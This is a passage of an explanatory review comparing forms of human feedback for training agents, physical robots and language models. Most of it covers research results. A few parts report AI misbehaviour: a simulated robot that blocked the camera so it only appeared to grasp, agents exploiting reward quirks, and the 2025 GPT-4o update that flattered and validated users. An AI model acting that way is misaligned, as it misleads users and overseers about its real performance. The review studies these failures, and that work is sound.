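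The demonstrations also took little time to record. The five recorded rounds of Montezuma's Revenge total about 20 minutes of play, while 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours at the 750 answers an hour that the researchers assumed. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, and a fifth of the recordings, usually a single round, was enough for a significant improvement. These figures don't include the years the game tester may have spent getting good at games.

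Ibarz and colleagues also ran the combined method with contractors instead of the program. The agents did about as well in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When the researchers added similar errors to the program's answers, the agents did much worse only in Montezuma's Revenge.

The other problems came from contractors who were trying to help. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the agent got stuck repeating fruitless moves. Rewarding progress in the same way in Enduro had produced a better agent than training on the real score. An agent that gets closer to overtaking in Enduro soon overtakes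 and scores, but an agent in Montezuma's Revenge can head in the right direction for a long time without scoring.

Both studies are out of date as measures of what agents can do, because later agents play Atari far better. But their reason for combining the two forms of feedback still holds for any learner that has to find good behaviour by chance before a teacher can approve of it.

### Six forms side by side

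*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, by Yannick Metz and three colleagues, compared six forms of feedback in ten environments. In six, simulated bodies learn to run, walk, hop or swim. In another, a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, and the remaining three are driving tasks. A program, rather than human teachers, produced 10,000 items of each form from clips of up to 50 steps, recorded while earlier agents were learning the same tasks.

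| Form | What the program supplied |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10, based on the clip's true reward |
| Comparison | The clip with the higher true reward, leaving out near-ties |
| Demonstration | A clip of an expert agent doing the task |
| Correction | An expert's clip paired with a worse one from the learner, both starting from the same situation |
| Description | The average true reward of a group of similar situations and actions |
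| Descriptive preference | Which of two such groups has the higher average reward |

The researchers trained a reward model on each form of feedback, froze it, and used it to train a new agent. They repeated this with five separate sets of feedback. In three environments, some forms produced agents as good as the experts. In other environments, including Ant (a four-legged body) and Swimmer, the agents were clearly worse than ones trained on the true reward.

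Descriptions and descriptive preferences usually gave the best results, though demonstrations were best in Swimmer. Other forms matched or beat comparisons in many of the environments, which is evidence against the common view that comparisons are the best default.

The success of descriptions is weak evidence of what a person could achieve by describing a task. The 10,000 clips contain up to 500,000 steps, which the program sorted into 10,000 groups, so a typical description gives the average reward of about 50 similar steps. A rating covers 50 consecutive steps, which may have little in common, and rounds the result to one of ten levels. Descriptions therefore come close to revealing the true reward function piece by piece. A person would have to assign a reward to an average set of joint angles and motor commands, which is very different from telling a robot to keep the glasses away from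 the edge of the table. The researchers acknowledge that descriptions would be difficult to collect from people.

The researchers also added noise to the feedback to simulate errors. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost the most accuracy, while those trained on descriptions were more stable. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final agent, especially with corrections. The researchers suspect that it keeps the reward model from giving too much weight to differences between nearly identical pairs. For demonstrations, they slightly altered the recorded situations and actions instead of recording a less skilled expert. A real beginner's mistake changes everything that follows it, so this test probably overstates how robust demonstrations are.

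A more accurate reward model did not reliably produce a better agent. In Humanoid, a two-legged body, agents came close to expert performance even though the learned rewards had little correlation with the true ones. In Ant, the correlation was high, but the agents fell short of expert performance. The Humanoid agents may not have needed a reward model that ranked mediocre behaviour correctly. A reward model that is accurate on recorded clips can also fail when a new agent reaches situations the clips don't cover. Christiano and colleagues saw this in Pong when they collected feedback only at the start of training. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. A developer who chooses a form of feedback by testing the reward model on old clips could therefore choose the wrong one.

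Finally, the researchers averaged the predictions of all six reward models, with and without extra weight for the more confident ones. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the combination matched the best single form. In Walker2d it did no better than the average single form, and sometimes did worse. An earlier HalfCheetah trial suggests that it matters which forms are combined. Corrections were the weakest form in that trial, and every pair without them did better than either of its forms alone. Averaging also uses every form for the same job, whereas in the Atari experiments demonstrations got the agent to the interesting parts of the game and comparisons then improved its play, so each form made up for a weakness in the other.

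### What a simulated expert can't show about people

A program can generate 10,000 items of feedback in one form about as easily as in another. Contractors in 2017 took three to five seconds per comparison, so 10,000 comparisons would take a person 8 to 14 hours. Giving 10,000 demonstrations of Humanoid would require someone who can control a whole body joint by joint, and possibly no one can. All six forms in the simulation came from one reward function or from experts trained on it, but a real teacher may demonstrate one style of walking and then rate another higher.

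Tests with people are fairly rare. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024 on learning from comparisons. In that work, researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms with people other than themselves.

Some recent studies test whether people can replace a simulated teacher within a single form of feedback. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on comparisons from people and from a program in seven control datasets. The average scores were 75.5 with people and 78.6 with the program. Most of the difference came from Walker2d, where one score fell from 108.1 with the program to 90.8 with people. For comparisons in simple control tasks, simulated teachers seem to be a reasonable substitute for people most of the time.

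There is less evidence on which form works best with people. With simulated feedback, the rating method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* learned faster than every rival in three of six movement tasks and reached higher final scores in four. Three of the rivals learned from comparisons and received the same number of answers, which required twice as many clips. But the rating method also chose its clips and timed its questions differently, and the eight human participants gave only ratings. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 participants used both ratings and comparisons and liked them equally, although they gave ratings faster.

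*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) fixed the teacher's time instead of the number of answers, which is a fairer test. Ten people spent 21 minutes with each of two tools, one for judging simulated robots in pairs and the other for judging them in groups that they could partly choose. People gave more useful feedback with the interactive groups than with the pairs. All ten had at least a year's experience with reinforcement learning, so they may have been unusually good at finding informative groups.

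A single "true" score also hides disagreements between teachers. In *LEMUR* (2026), two of the researchers taught the same simulated runner, one preferring speed and the other calm, low-effort movement. Each gave 200 comparisons in under half an hour, and one training run produced a set of policies that balanced the two preferences. This shows that the method can work with human answers, but it doesn't show how well newcomers would do.

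None of these studies asked the same people to use all six forms. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) built a platform that could support such a test by collecting several forms from crowd workers. But according to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, *Uni-RLHF* described five forms and collected labelled data for only two.

### Which properties of a task matter

**If people can perform the task**, even a few demonstrations are a good start, as long as something else can later correct the demonstrator's bad habits. People may also be able to show a movement without controlling the robot. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used human ratings and one video of a backflip to teach an agent the movement.

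Comparisons, ratings, praise and criticism all depend on **whether people can judge the result**, which can be hard even in tasks that look easy. When trained on human comparisons, the 2017 agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was meant to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Adding thick lines to the picture helped the evaluators judge depth and solved the problem. For Atari, the researchers told contractors to play each game for five minutes before judging it.

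A developer may be able to tell from the first batch of comparisons whether good behaviour is hard to find. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, a large share of clip pairs tied because neither clip earned any points. If most early pairs are ties, more comparisons probably won't help much until someone provides a demonstration.

The best form of feedback depends partly on how soon the results of an action show. Praise and criticism work best when the teacher can see at once whether an action was good. Comparisons of clips can cover longer delays, but only up to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per answer but less helpful per frame. Very short clips wasted time because people needed a moment to understand the situation. The researchers also told contractors to judge only what they saw, so a disaster just after the end of a clip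 didn't count.

Demonstrations show the delayed results of actions, but an agent doesn't always learn from them. In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before its air runs out, and the expert must have surfaced many times to average 74,374 points. The agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained never learned to surface, with or without the expert's recordings. The researchers had replaced the breaks between games with a small penalty, and an agent that stayed underwater gained more from the extra shooting time than it lost when the air ran out.

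## Which forms work best for physical robots?

When a physical robot fails, someone usually has to put everything back before it can try again. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), a study of a robot hand that can move in 16 independent ways, notes that each exploratory mistake uses up robot time, resets and attention to the hardware.

Physical robots need feedback that works within a few attempts. A robot's body also gives the teacher more options, such as holding the arm, pushing it or taking over the controls halfway through a task.

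### Demonstrations get the robot started

People usually demonstrate a task by guiding the robot's arm by hand or by steering the robot from a distance (teleoperation). Both methods give the robot an outline of the whole task, but the teacher's own body can limit what they show. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes a teacher who can't reach the far side of a table, so every demonstration stops short. The same teacher could still compare two movements that do reach the far side.

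Demonstrations also take a lot of work. Bıyık writes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that adapting a general-purpose robot model to a new task typically takes hundreds of good demonstrations, usually given by teleoperation. One faster option is for people to film their own hand doing the task. A program called HAND then tracks the hand's path and retrieves similar movements from the robot's old recordings. Filming takes about a fifth as long as teleoperation, but this method only helps if the recordings contain something similar.

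Even good demonstrations don't cover every mistake a robot can make. If the robot grips a glass slightly too low and no demonstrator ever did that, it has no example of how to recover, and its next movement may make things worse. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose robot models, reports that demonstrations can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

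Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, measured this on two-armed robots doing five tasks, including folding a T-shirt and packing a phone into its box. After training on demonstrations alone, the robots succeeded 36.3% of the time on average. The criteria were strict enough that moving the vase by more than 2 cm in the flower-arranging task counted as a failure. Six people who teleoperated the robots under the same criteria succeeded only about 81% of the time.

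### Pushing the arm or moving the laptop

A physical correction changes only part of a movement, so it suits a robot that already has the task roughly right. In Mehta and Losey's user study, people could correct the robot when it used two of the algorithms, but they kept giving full demonstrations because the robot was still too far from doing the task after two demonstrations.

Corrections can also be ambiguous. When someone drags the arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the edge of the table, takes a longer path and changes its posture. The robot can't tell which of these changes the person wanted. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes correcting the scene instead. The robot repeats the same movement while the person rearranges the objects until the movement becomes acceptable. Only the objects that moved can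 explain why it became acceptable. A person can also use scene edits to express preferences unrelated to the robot's position, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop.

The researchers tested this with a cup next to a laptop, where the robot had to avoid only the laptop. When the feedback came from moving the robot, every model learned to avoid the place where both objects had been. When it came from moving the laptop, one model learned a preference close to the true one. This model's input included the gripper's position relative to each object, so moving the laptop to the left had the same effect as moving the gripper to the right. Two other models, which were more flexible, learned to avoid too wide an area, and an older method never linked the preference to the laptop.

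Ngui and colleagues produced all the feedback themselves, using a virtual robot and virtual objects. The experiment shows that scene edits can separate preferences that pushes conflate, but not whether ordinary users would choose useful edits.

### "More to the left"

A teacher who can't show the right action may still know how to improve the last one. In *CueLearner* (2025), Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues use relative feedback, where the teacher gives a direction, such as "more to the left", but not a distance. A neural network learns to predict these directions, then adjusts the robot's planned action in small steps until the predicted adjustments become negligible. During training, the network guides every second attempt, and the robot explores by itself in the others.

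The researchers used simulated teachers to compare relative feedback with right-or-wrong labels and demonstrations. In one task, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal without hitting anything. It needed 350 to 500 relative labels, almost ten times as many right-or-wrong labels, or only 50 to 100 demonstrated actions. Demonstrations probably did so well because heading straight for the goal usually works, and a robot can learn that from a few examples. In a harder billiards task, relative feedback matched or slightly beat the same number of demonstrations, and right-or-wrong feedback took five times as many labels.

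In a final test, the researchers gave the feedback themselves, marking each action as fine, too far clockwise or too far anticlockwise. They gave 500 labels in under 40 minutes, or less than five seconds each. At that pace, ten times as many right-or-wrong labels would take more than six hours. The robot trained in simulation and then got through real obstacle courses with few collisions.

Relative feedback works less well when the robot needs to change a lot. After the researchers rotated the simulated robot's distance sensor by 15°, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 labels raised it to 82%. In a very different building with doorways and narrow corridors, feedback lowered the success rate from 68% to 61% when the network could turn the robot in any direction. A route planner with the same freedom reached 93%, so better actions were available. Each small adjustment takes the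 robot further from the actions the teacher labelled, and the network's predictions become less reliable.

### Combining demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

Mehta and Losey combine comparisons with demonstrations and corrections by turning all the feedback into pairs of movements for training one reward model. To get more pairs from each demonstration or correction, the algorithm makes slightly distorted copies of it. A demonstration should score higher than its copies, and a corrected segment should score higher than its own copies and the robot's original segment. The algorithm makes no copies for comparisons, because the preferred movement may still be poor.

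A planner then calculates the movement with the highest predicted reward, so the robot doesn't need to practise by trial and error next to the teacher. Teaching and learning took about 10 minutes in total, compared with more than 15 for two methods that used reinforcement learning.

In the user study, 15 people taught a real robot arm. Five taught it to carry a cup close to the table, five to keep its distance from them, and five to scoop and pour. Everyone tried four algorithms and gave each one six pieces of feedback. The combined method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons, in that order because an earlier proof showed that demonstrations should come before comparisons. It clearly beat the two reinforcement learning rivals in every task, but clearly beat the third rival, which copied people's actions, only in the distance task. People rated the combined method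 as the best learner but did not find it significantly easier to teach.

The algorithms differed in more than the feedback they used, so this study can't show that mixing forms caused the improvement. A simulation that kept the algorithm the same provides better evidence. With six pieces of feedback from simulated teachers, using all three forms worked better than any one or two. Corrections alone worked better than demonstrations alone, which the researchers attribute to timing. The robot updated its behaviour after each correction, so the next one addressed its current mistakes, whereas the demonstrations all came before the first update.

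**More feedback can make a robot worse** if its model leaves out something the teacher cares about. Mehta and Losey showed this with 500 simulated teachers who cared about the robot's distance from a bowl, its height above a table and its distance from a ball. They compared their method with DemPref, an algorithm that learns how much weight to give each feature on a fixed list. DemPref did better than their method when the list was complete, but when one feature was missing, DemPref's performance declined as it received more comparisons.

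Suppose the missing feature is the distance from the ball, and the teacher chooses a path that avoids the ball but also happens to be higher. DemPref can only attribute the choice to a preference for height, and further answers can reinforce the mistake. Mehta and Losey's method did better here because its neural network learns directly from the robot's situation, without a list of features. If a robot gets worse as feedback accumulates, a developer should check whether its model is missing a feature before collecting more feedback.

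### Taking over from the robot

In a live intervention, a person watches the robot work and takes control when something goes wrong. The person's actions show how to recover from a situation the robot got into itself, which ordinary demonstrations may never cover. The takeover also suggests that the robot's preceding actions were bad, although it doesn't show which one caused the problem.

The simplest algorithms imitate only the person's actions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) traces this approach to DAgger, which asks an expert what to do in situations the learner has reached, and to HG-DAgger, which lets the supervisor decide when to take over. Yu and colleagues used HG-DAgger but trained only on one-second sequences that were entirely under human control and came from attempts that succeeded. They also discarded the start of each takeover, when operators may hesitate or move abruptly.

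Other algorithms also learn from what the robot did or planned to do. Some penalize the robot whenever a person steps in. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) turns a takeover into a comparison between the movement the robot had planned and the one the person made instead, with both starting from the same position and covering the same length of time. It is still unclear how much such negative examples add. *FailPoint-X* (2026) introduces a benchmark to test this and whether training on recoveries helps more than the same amount of extra training on demonstrations.

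As with an emergency stop, a decision not to intervene can be informative too. The MILE algorithm, which Bıyık describes, uses roughly this formula:

probability of taking over = Φ(value of the person's action − value of the action the person expects from the robot − cost of intervening)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose intervening takes 1 unit of effort. If the owner expects the robot to place a glass so badly that acting themselves would be worth 2 units more, they take over with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If they expect it to do as well as they would, the probability is Φ(−1), or 16%. An owner who watches and does nothing is therefore about five times as likely to expect a good placement as a bad one. But owners act on what they expect, so they may take over from a robot that was about to do the right thing.

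Human takeovers are also less reliable than many algorithms assume. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with teleoperation supervised a simulated robot during training. They tended to step in when it stopped making progress, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Every participant was also less efficient, relative to the shortest solution, when intervening than when demonstrating. Controlling a more complicated body may add to the problem. *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers of humanoid robots as a mix of good and bad examples, and cites evidence that a mismatch at the handover can make the robot's pose jump.

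Reinforcement learning can partly make up for imperfect takeovers because the robot also learns from whether it succeeds. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), HIL-SERL reached 100% success on nearly all its tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of real-world training, while HG-DAgger averaged 49.7%. People also needed to intervene less as training went on.

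HIL-SERL does much worse on some harder tasks, at least in tests by researchers proposing alternatives. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), it reached 10.0% on an assembly task after 140 minutes, while a version that also learned from preferences reached 62.5% after 122 minutes. In *Res-HIL* (2026), HIL-SERL failed completely on two cable-handling tasks. That study's own method, which started from 20 demonstrations and added interventions, beat a policy trained on 100 demonstrations in all five tasks.

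Some of the help may not need to come from a person. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaced human takeovers with automatic ones based on a single demonstration. Its robots reached 100% success at least as quickly as HIL-SERL in five of six tasks.

### How developers combine the forms

Several large developers now start with demonstrations, add human corrections and then let the robot learn from its own attempts. They apply this to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

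*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, Physical Intelligence's version. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and a second model learns to predict how many steps remain until success. RECAP uses these predictions to estimate each action's advantage and labels the action "positive" or "negative". The robot's policy trains on all the actions with their labels. When the robot is working, the policy receives the "positive" label, so it produces the kind of action that went with good results.

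Human corrections always get the "positive" label. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes experts always correct well. The results in *Q-OIL* cast doubt on that assumption. Amin and colleagues also say that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and do little to improve subtler qualities such as speed. The robot gets faster through its own practice, because every extra step lowers its reward.

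The final model succeeded at least 90% of the time at making espresso, assembling boxes, and folding T-shirts and shorts, but less often at folding more varied laundry. Practice on the robot, with some corrections, more than doubled the number of successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry and roughly halved the failure rate. But corrections weren't always necessary. In a separate test, the robot learned to stop folding shirts with the collar facing down, succeeding 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts without any corrections.

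Yu and colleagues went further and stopped collecting corrections in the last stage. Up to 96 robots worked by themselves while people only reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The robots imitated their own successes. When an attempt failed, the algorithm took up to three seconds of video from just before the end, searched the successful attempts for similar moments, and gave those moments extra weight in training. The success rates below come from 120 trials per task on two robots that had supplied no training data.

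| Task | After demonstrations and corrections | After success-or-failure labels |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone | 79.2% | 98.3% |
| Average | 81.0% | 97.3% |

A success-or-failure label carries little information, but it was enough at this stage because the robots already succeeded often and had plenty of good attempts to copy. This approach also needed a large fleet. With only eight robots, the last stage worsened the policies for stool assembly and phone packing.

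Collecting corrections on more robots eventually stopped helping with the two phone tasks and lowered success at stool assembly. The researchers suggest that people may not have been able to supervise so many robots properly. They didn't test the stages in a different order, so the results show that this order works but not that it is the best.

The food-delivery company Meituan uses a similar sequence. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes adding the human-controlled parts of successful attempts to the demonstrations, then applying RECAP.

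Developers also count interventions to measure how well a robot works alone. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a low count can mislead, because the supervisor may have let more failures happen. A second measure, such as the number of repeated missed grasps, helps. Physical Intelligence reports that adding data from a partner company, Weave, to a laundry robot's early training halved interventions and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%.

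People agree on what counts as success in all these tasks, but in many household tasks it depends on the user's taste. Comparisons, ratings and spoken instructions are most useful once a robot works reasonably well and must adapt to a particular person. Bıyık's group used comparisons and ratings to learn which walking patterns people preferred in a powered leg exoskeleton. The group also found that learning from spoken feedback, such as a request to cut a dessert into larger slices, took almost half as long as learning from comparisons, because the user had to watch only one attempt.

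## Which forms work best for language models?

A language model can write ten answers to the same question in seconds, with no scene to reset between attempts. People can usually read a short answer faster than they could write one. Both facts favour asking people to judge answers rather than write demonstrations, although developers still start with demonstrations.

They do so because a language model starts out as a base model, which only predicts how a text will continue and doesn't yet answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of Italy. It may respond with another quiz question, since quiz questions usually come in lists. A person's choice between two such responses would teach the model about as little as a choice between two clips of aimless wandering in Montezuma's Revenge.

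### Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic checks

OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers to 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Finally, the language model practised on 31,000 prompts, scored only by the reward model.

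Ranking saved reading time. A contractor who puts four answers in order supplies 6 comparisons, and one who orders nine supplies 36, after reading the prompt only once. To keep the language model from exploiting errors in the reward model, the researchers penalised it for drifting away from what it had learned by imitation:

reward = reward model's score − w × log(probability of the answer now ÷ its probability after imitation)

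The number w sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely loses 2.3 × w from its score, so it needs a clearly higher score to be worth giving that often.

Contractors preferred the finished model to one trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The researchers added comparisons to the demonstrations, so the experiment shows that comparisons helped, but not that they would help more than spending the same number of hours writing more demonstrations.

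Comparisons are a poor way to teach mathematics, because a rater may choose a wrong answer that reads well. Developers therefore use automatic checks where they can. A program compares the model's final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. This costs little per attempt and doesn't depend on anyone's taste. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that the developer still has to decide what to reward besides correctness, such as style or the length of the reasoning.

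*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon combined all three forms in eight stages. The model first imitated nine million examples from public datasets, many of them written by other language models. This took about 13 days on 512 GPUs. The model then trained on mathematics and coding with automatic checks, followed by instruction-following with a language model as the judge, and three stages of practice with tools. Only the last stage rewarded general preferences. In most stages, the researchers dropped problems that the model always solved or never solved, since identical results on every attempt give it nothing to learn from.

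They put preferences last because the preference reward is the easiest to exploit, and training on it late gives the model less time to do so. But the order isn't settled. *What Broke & Why* puts preferences before automatic checks, and Chang and colleagues say that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than controlled tests.

The preference stage clearly improved open-ended writing. Rufus-Air's win rate against an older GPT-4 model rose from 83% to 89% on hard prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing, as judged by another language model. But the reward model couldn't reliably score prompts with complicated constraints, so the researchers left those out, along with agent tasks.

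Chang and colleagues collected no new human feedback for this work and used a publicly available reward model in place of raters. Larger developers still pay for human judgement. Anthropic says in its July 2026 report on the model Claude Opus 5 that it hires crowd workers to choose between answers, evaluate safety and carry out adversarial testing.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

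Developers who ask people for feedback have to decide whether to have them score each answer or choose between answers. People may apply different standards in the two formats, so developers can't decide only by calculating how much information each one carries.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and comparisons for the same 500 pairs of answers. People rated each answer from 1 to 7 or, for the comparisons, picked the better answer or declared a tie. The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs.

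Ratings and comparisons favoured opposite answers in only 14.2% of pairs. In the other mismatches, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. People disagree with each other about as much as the two formats do. When the researchers checked one person's choices against the majority of three others, with half credit if only one side called a tie, agreement was 62.7%. The same scoring gives about 63% agreement between ratings and comparisons. Much of the apparent conflict between the formats may therefore be ordinary disagreement between people.

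The choice of format can still change which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using feedback from GPT-3.5 instead of people. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from the same language model, and people judged those answers against ones from an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised the win rate.

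| How people judged the results | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| By rating | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

People who compared answers put the comparison-trained model well ahead of the rating-trained one, while people who rated answers found the two about equal. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement. Comparisons also cost more. Five answers to a question produce five ratings or ten pairs to compare, and Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for GPT-3.5's ratings and $600 for its comparisons.

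*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a fairer test of training, using feedback from hired annotators who first scored two answers and then compared them. The two formats matched much more closely here, with a correlation of 0.90 between the gap in scores and the strength of the preference, probably because each annotator scored and compared the answers in one sitting and the researchers averaged the three most similar judgements. Comparisons still caught differences that the scores missed, as annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

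The researchers then trained reward models on each kind of feedback and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring how strong the preference was | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strong preferences counting more | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with strong preferences counting more | 93.7 |

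Ratings and comparisons performed almost equally well, even though the test was made of pairs, which should favor comparisons if anything. Using both worked best. It also seems worth the small extra effort to ask how much better the preferred response is, since this added more than a point when the researchers trained on comparisons alone.

These results depend on heavy filtering. Wang and colleagues dropped the 10% of tasks on which annotators disagreed most and another 22% on which their preferences roughly cancelled out. This raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it also meant that the reward models weren't trained on the questions that divided people.

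People may have no real preference between some answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons three days later and chose the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a person who rated the same short greeting three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. The study attributes 57% of such inconsistencies to content that gave people no basis for a stable opinion, and 32% to content that they could reasonably judge by conflicting standards. Collecting more ratings of greetings would average out the noise but reveal nothing useful.

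The feedback format also affects how easily language models that act as judges can be misled. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), adding a distracting feature to an answer reversed 35% of the judges' pairwise choices but only 9% of their scores. Developers who replace human raters with a model can't assume that the best format for people is also best for the model.

### Labels, marks and written criticism

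A comparison requires two answers, but a user normally sees only one. The simplest feedback on a single answer is a label, such as approve or reject. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, describes two ways to train on such labels. A model can imitate the approved answers, but then it learns nothing from the rejected ones. It can also learn from both kinds by training a built-in classifier that steers it away from text people would reject.

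Like a score, a label doesn't show where the problem is. Fernandes and colleagues give the example of a Portuguese sentence meaning "The best food in the world is Portuguese", which a program translates as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". Professional translators can mark "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error, or correct both words. Such marks were already standard for evaluating translations, but according to the survey, developers had not yet made full use of them to improve models.

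Written criticism can also explain how to fix a problem. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a person criticised an answer and the model wrote several revisions. The researchers picked the revision that best followed the criticism, then trained the model to give such answers on its first try. This turns criticism into demonstrations that nobody has to write by hand. The method works only if the model can follow the criticism, and at the time only large models could. When the researchers asked models to remove offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smallest 1%.

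The learner's ability still matters with much newer models. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models criticise each other's failed attempts at mathematics, programming and logic problems. Each model served as both teacher and learner, and the learner had up to ten attempts at each problem. Depending on the type of problem, which model was the learner explained 77% to 97% of the variation in improvement, while which model was the teacher explained only 1% to 12%.

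Much of the improvement on the mathematics problems came from simply trying again, which raised the success rate by about 21 points, to 43.9%. Feedback from the best teacher for each learner raised it to 60.5%. Developers should therefore compare written feedback with retrying alone before crediting the feedback for an improvement. All the teachers were models, so the results can't show how much human teachers differ.

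Training on reasons can even make a model a worse judge. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to explain their choices and trained a model to write such an explanation before naming the better answer. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for a version that only named the better answer. The model may have learned to imitate the wording of the explanations at the expense of the judgement. The study tested only one way of using reasons to train a judge, so it doesn't rule out using them to revise answers.

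### What happened when ChatGPT learned from its users

Hired raters usually judge answers to other people's questions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had to guess what the writer of a prompt wanted. Users know what they meant, and they give feedback for free. But relying on their feedback can go wrong, as it did for OpenAI in April 2025.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company normally trains its models on ideal answers from people or other models, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. For an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April and began withdrawing it three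 days later.

OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the clicks did carry some useful information. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent information, and OpenAI gave only an early assessment of the causes, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the damage came from the clicks.

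OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. It had no specific test for sycophancy, and the results of its general tests looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the trial and launched the model. Its user trials draw on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained partly to earn clicks will tend to do well on a test that counts clicks, even if it has learned the wrong behaviour.

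OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user can tell at once whether an answer is pleasant, but may not learn for weeks whether the advice was good. Ryan Lowe, one of the InstructGPT researchers, went further in a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

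Developers can at least tell hired raters what to look for, which they can't do with millions of users. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to prioritize helpfulness when providing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Hired raters can still reward flattery. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite evidence that training on human preferences can amplify sycophancy, though they say it is unclear how much of the problem this training causes.

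Users also give feedback without clicking anything, by editing a draft, rephrasing a question or accepting a suggestion. Fernandes and colleagues describe several early attempts to use such behaviour. In 2018, researchers used signals from users' queries to train a translation system. In 2019, others trained a chatbot to imitate its users' replies and to ask for feedback when it predicted that a user was dissatisfied.

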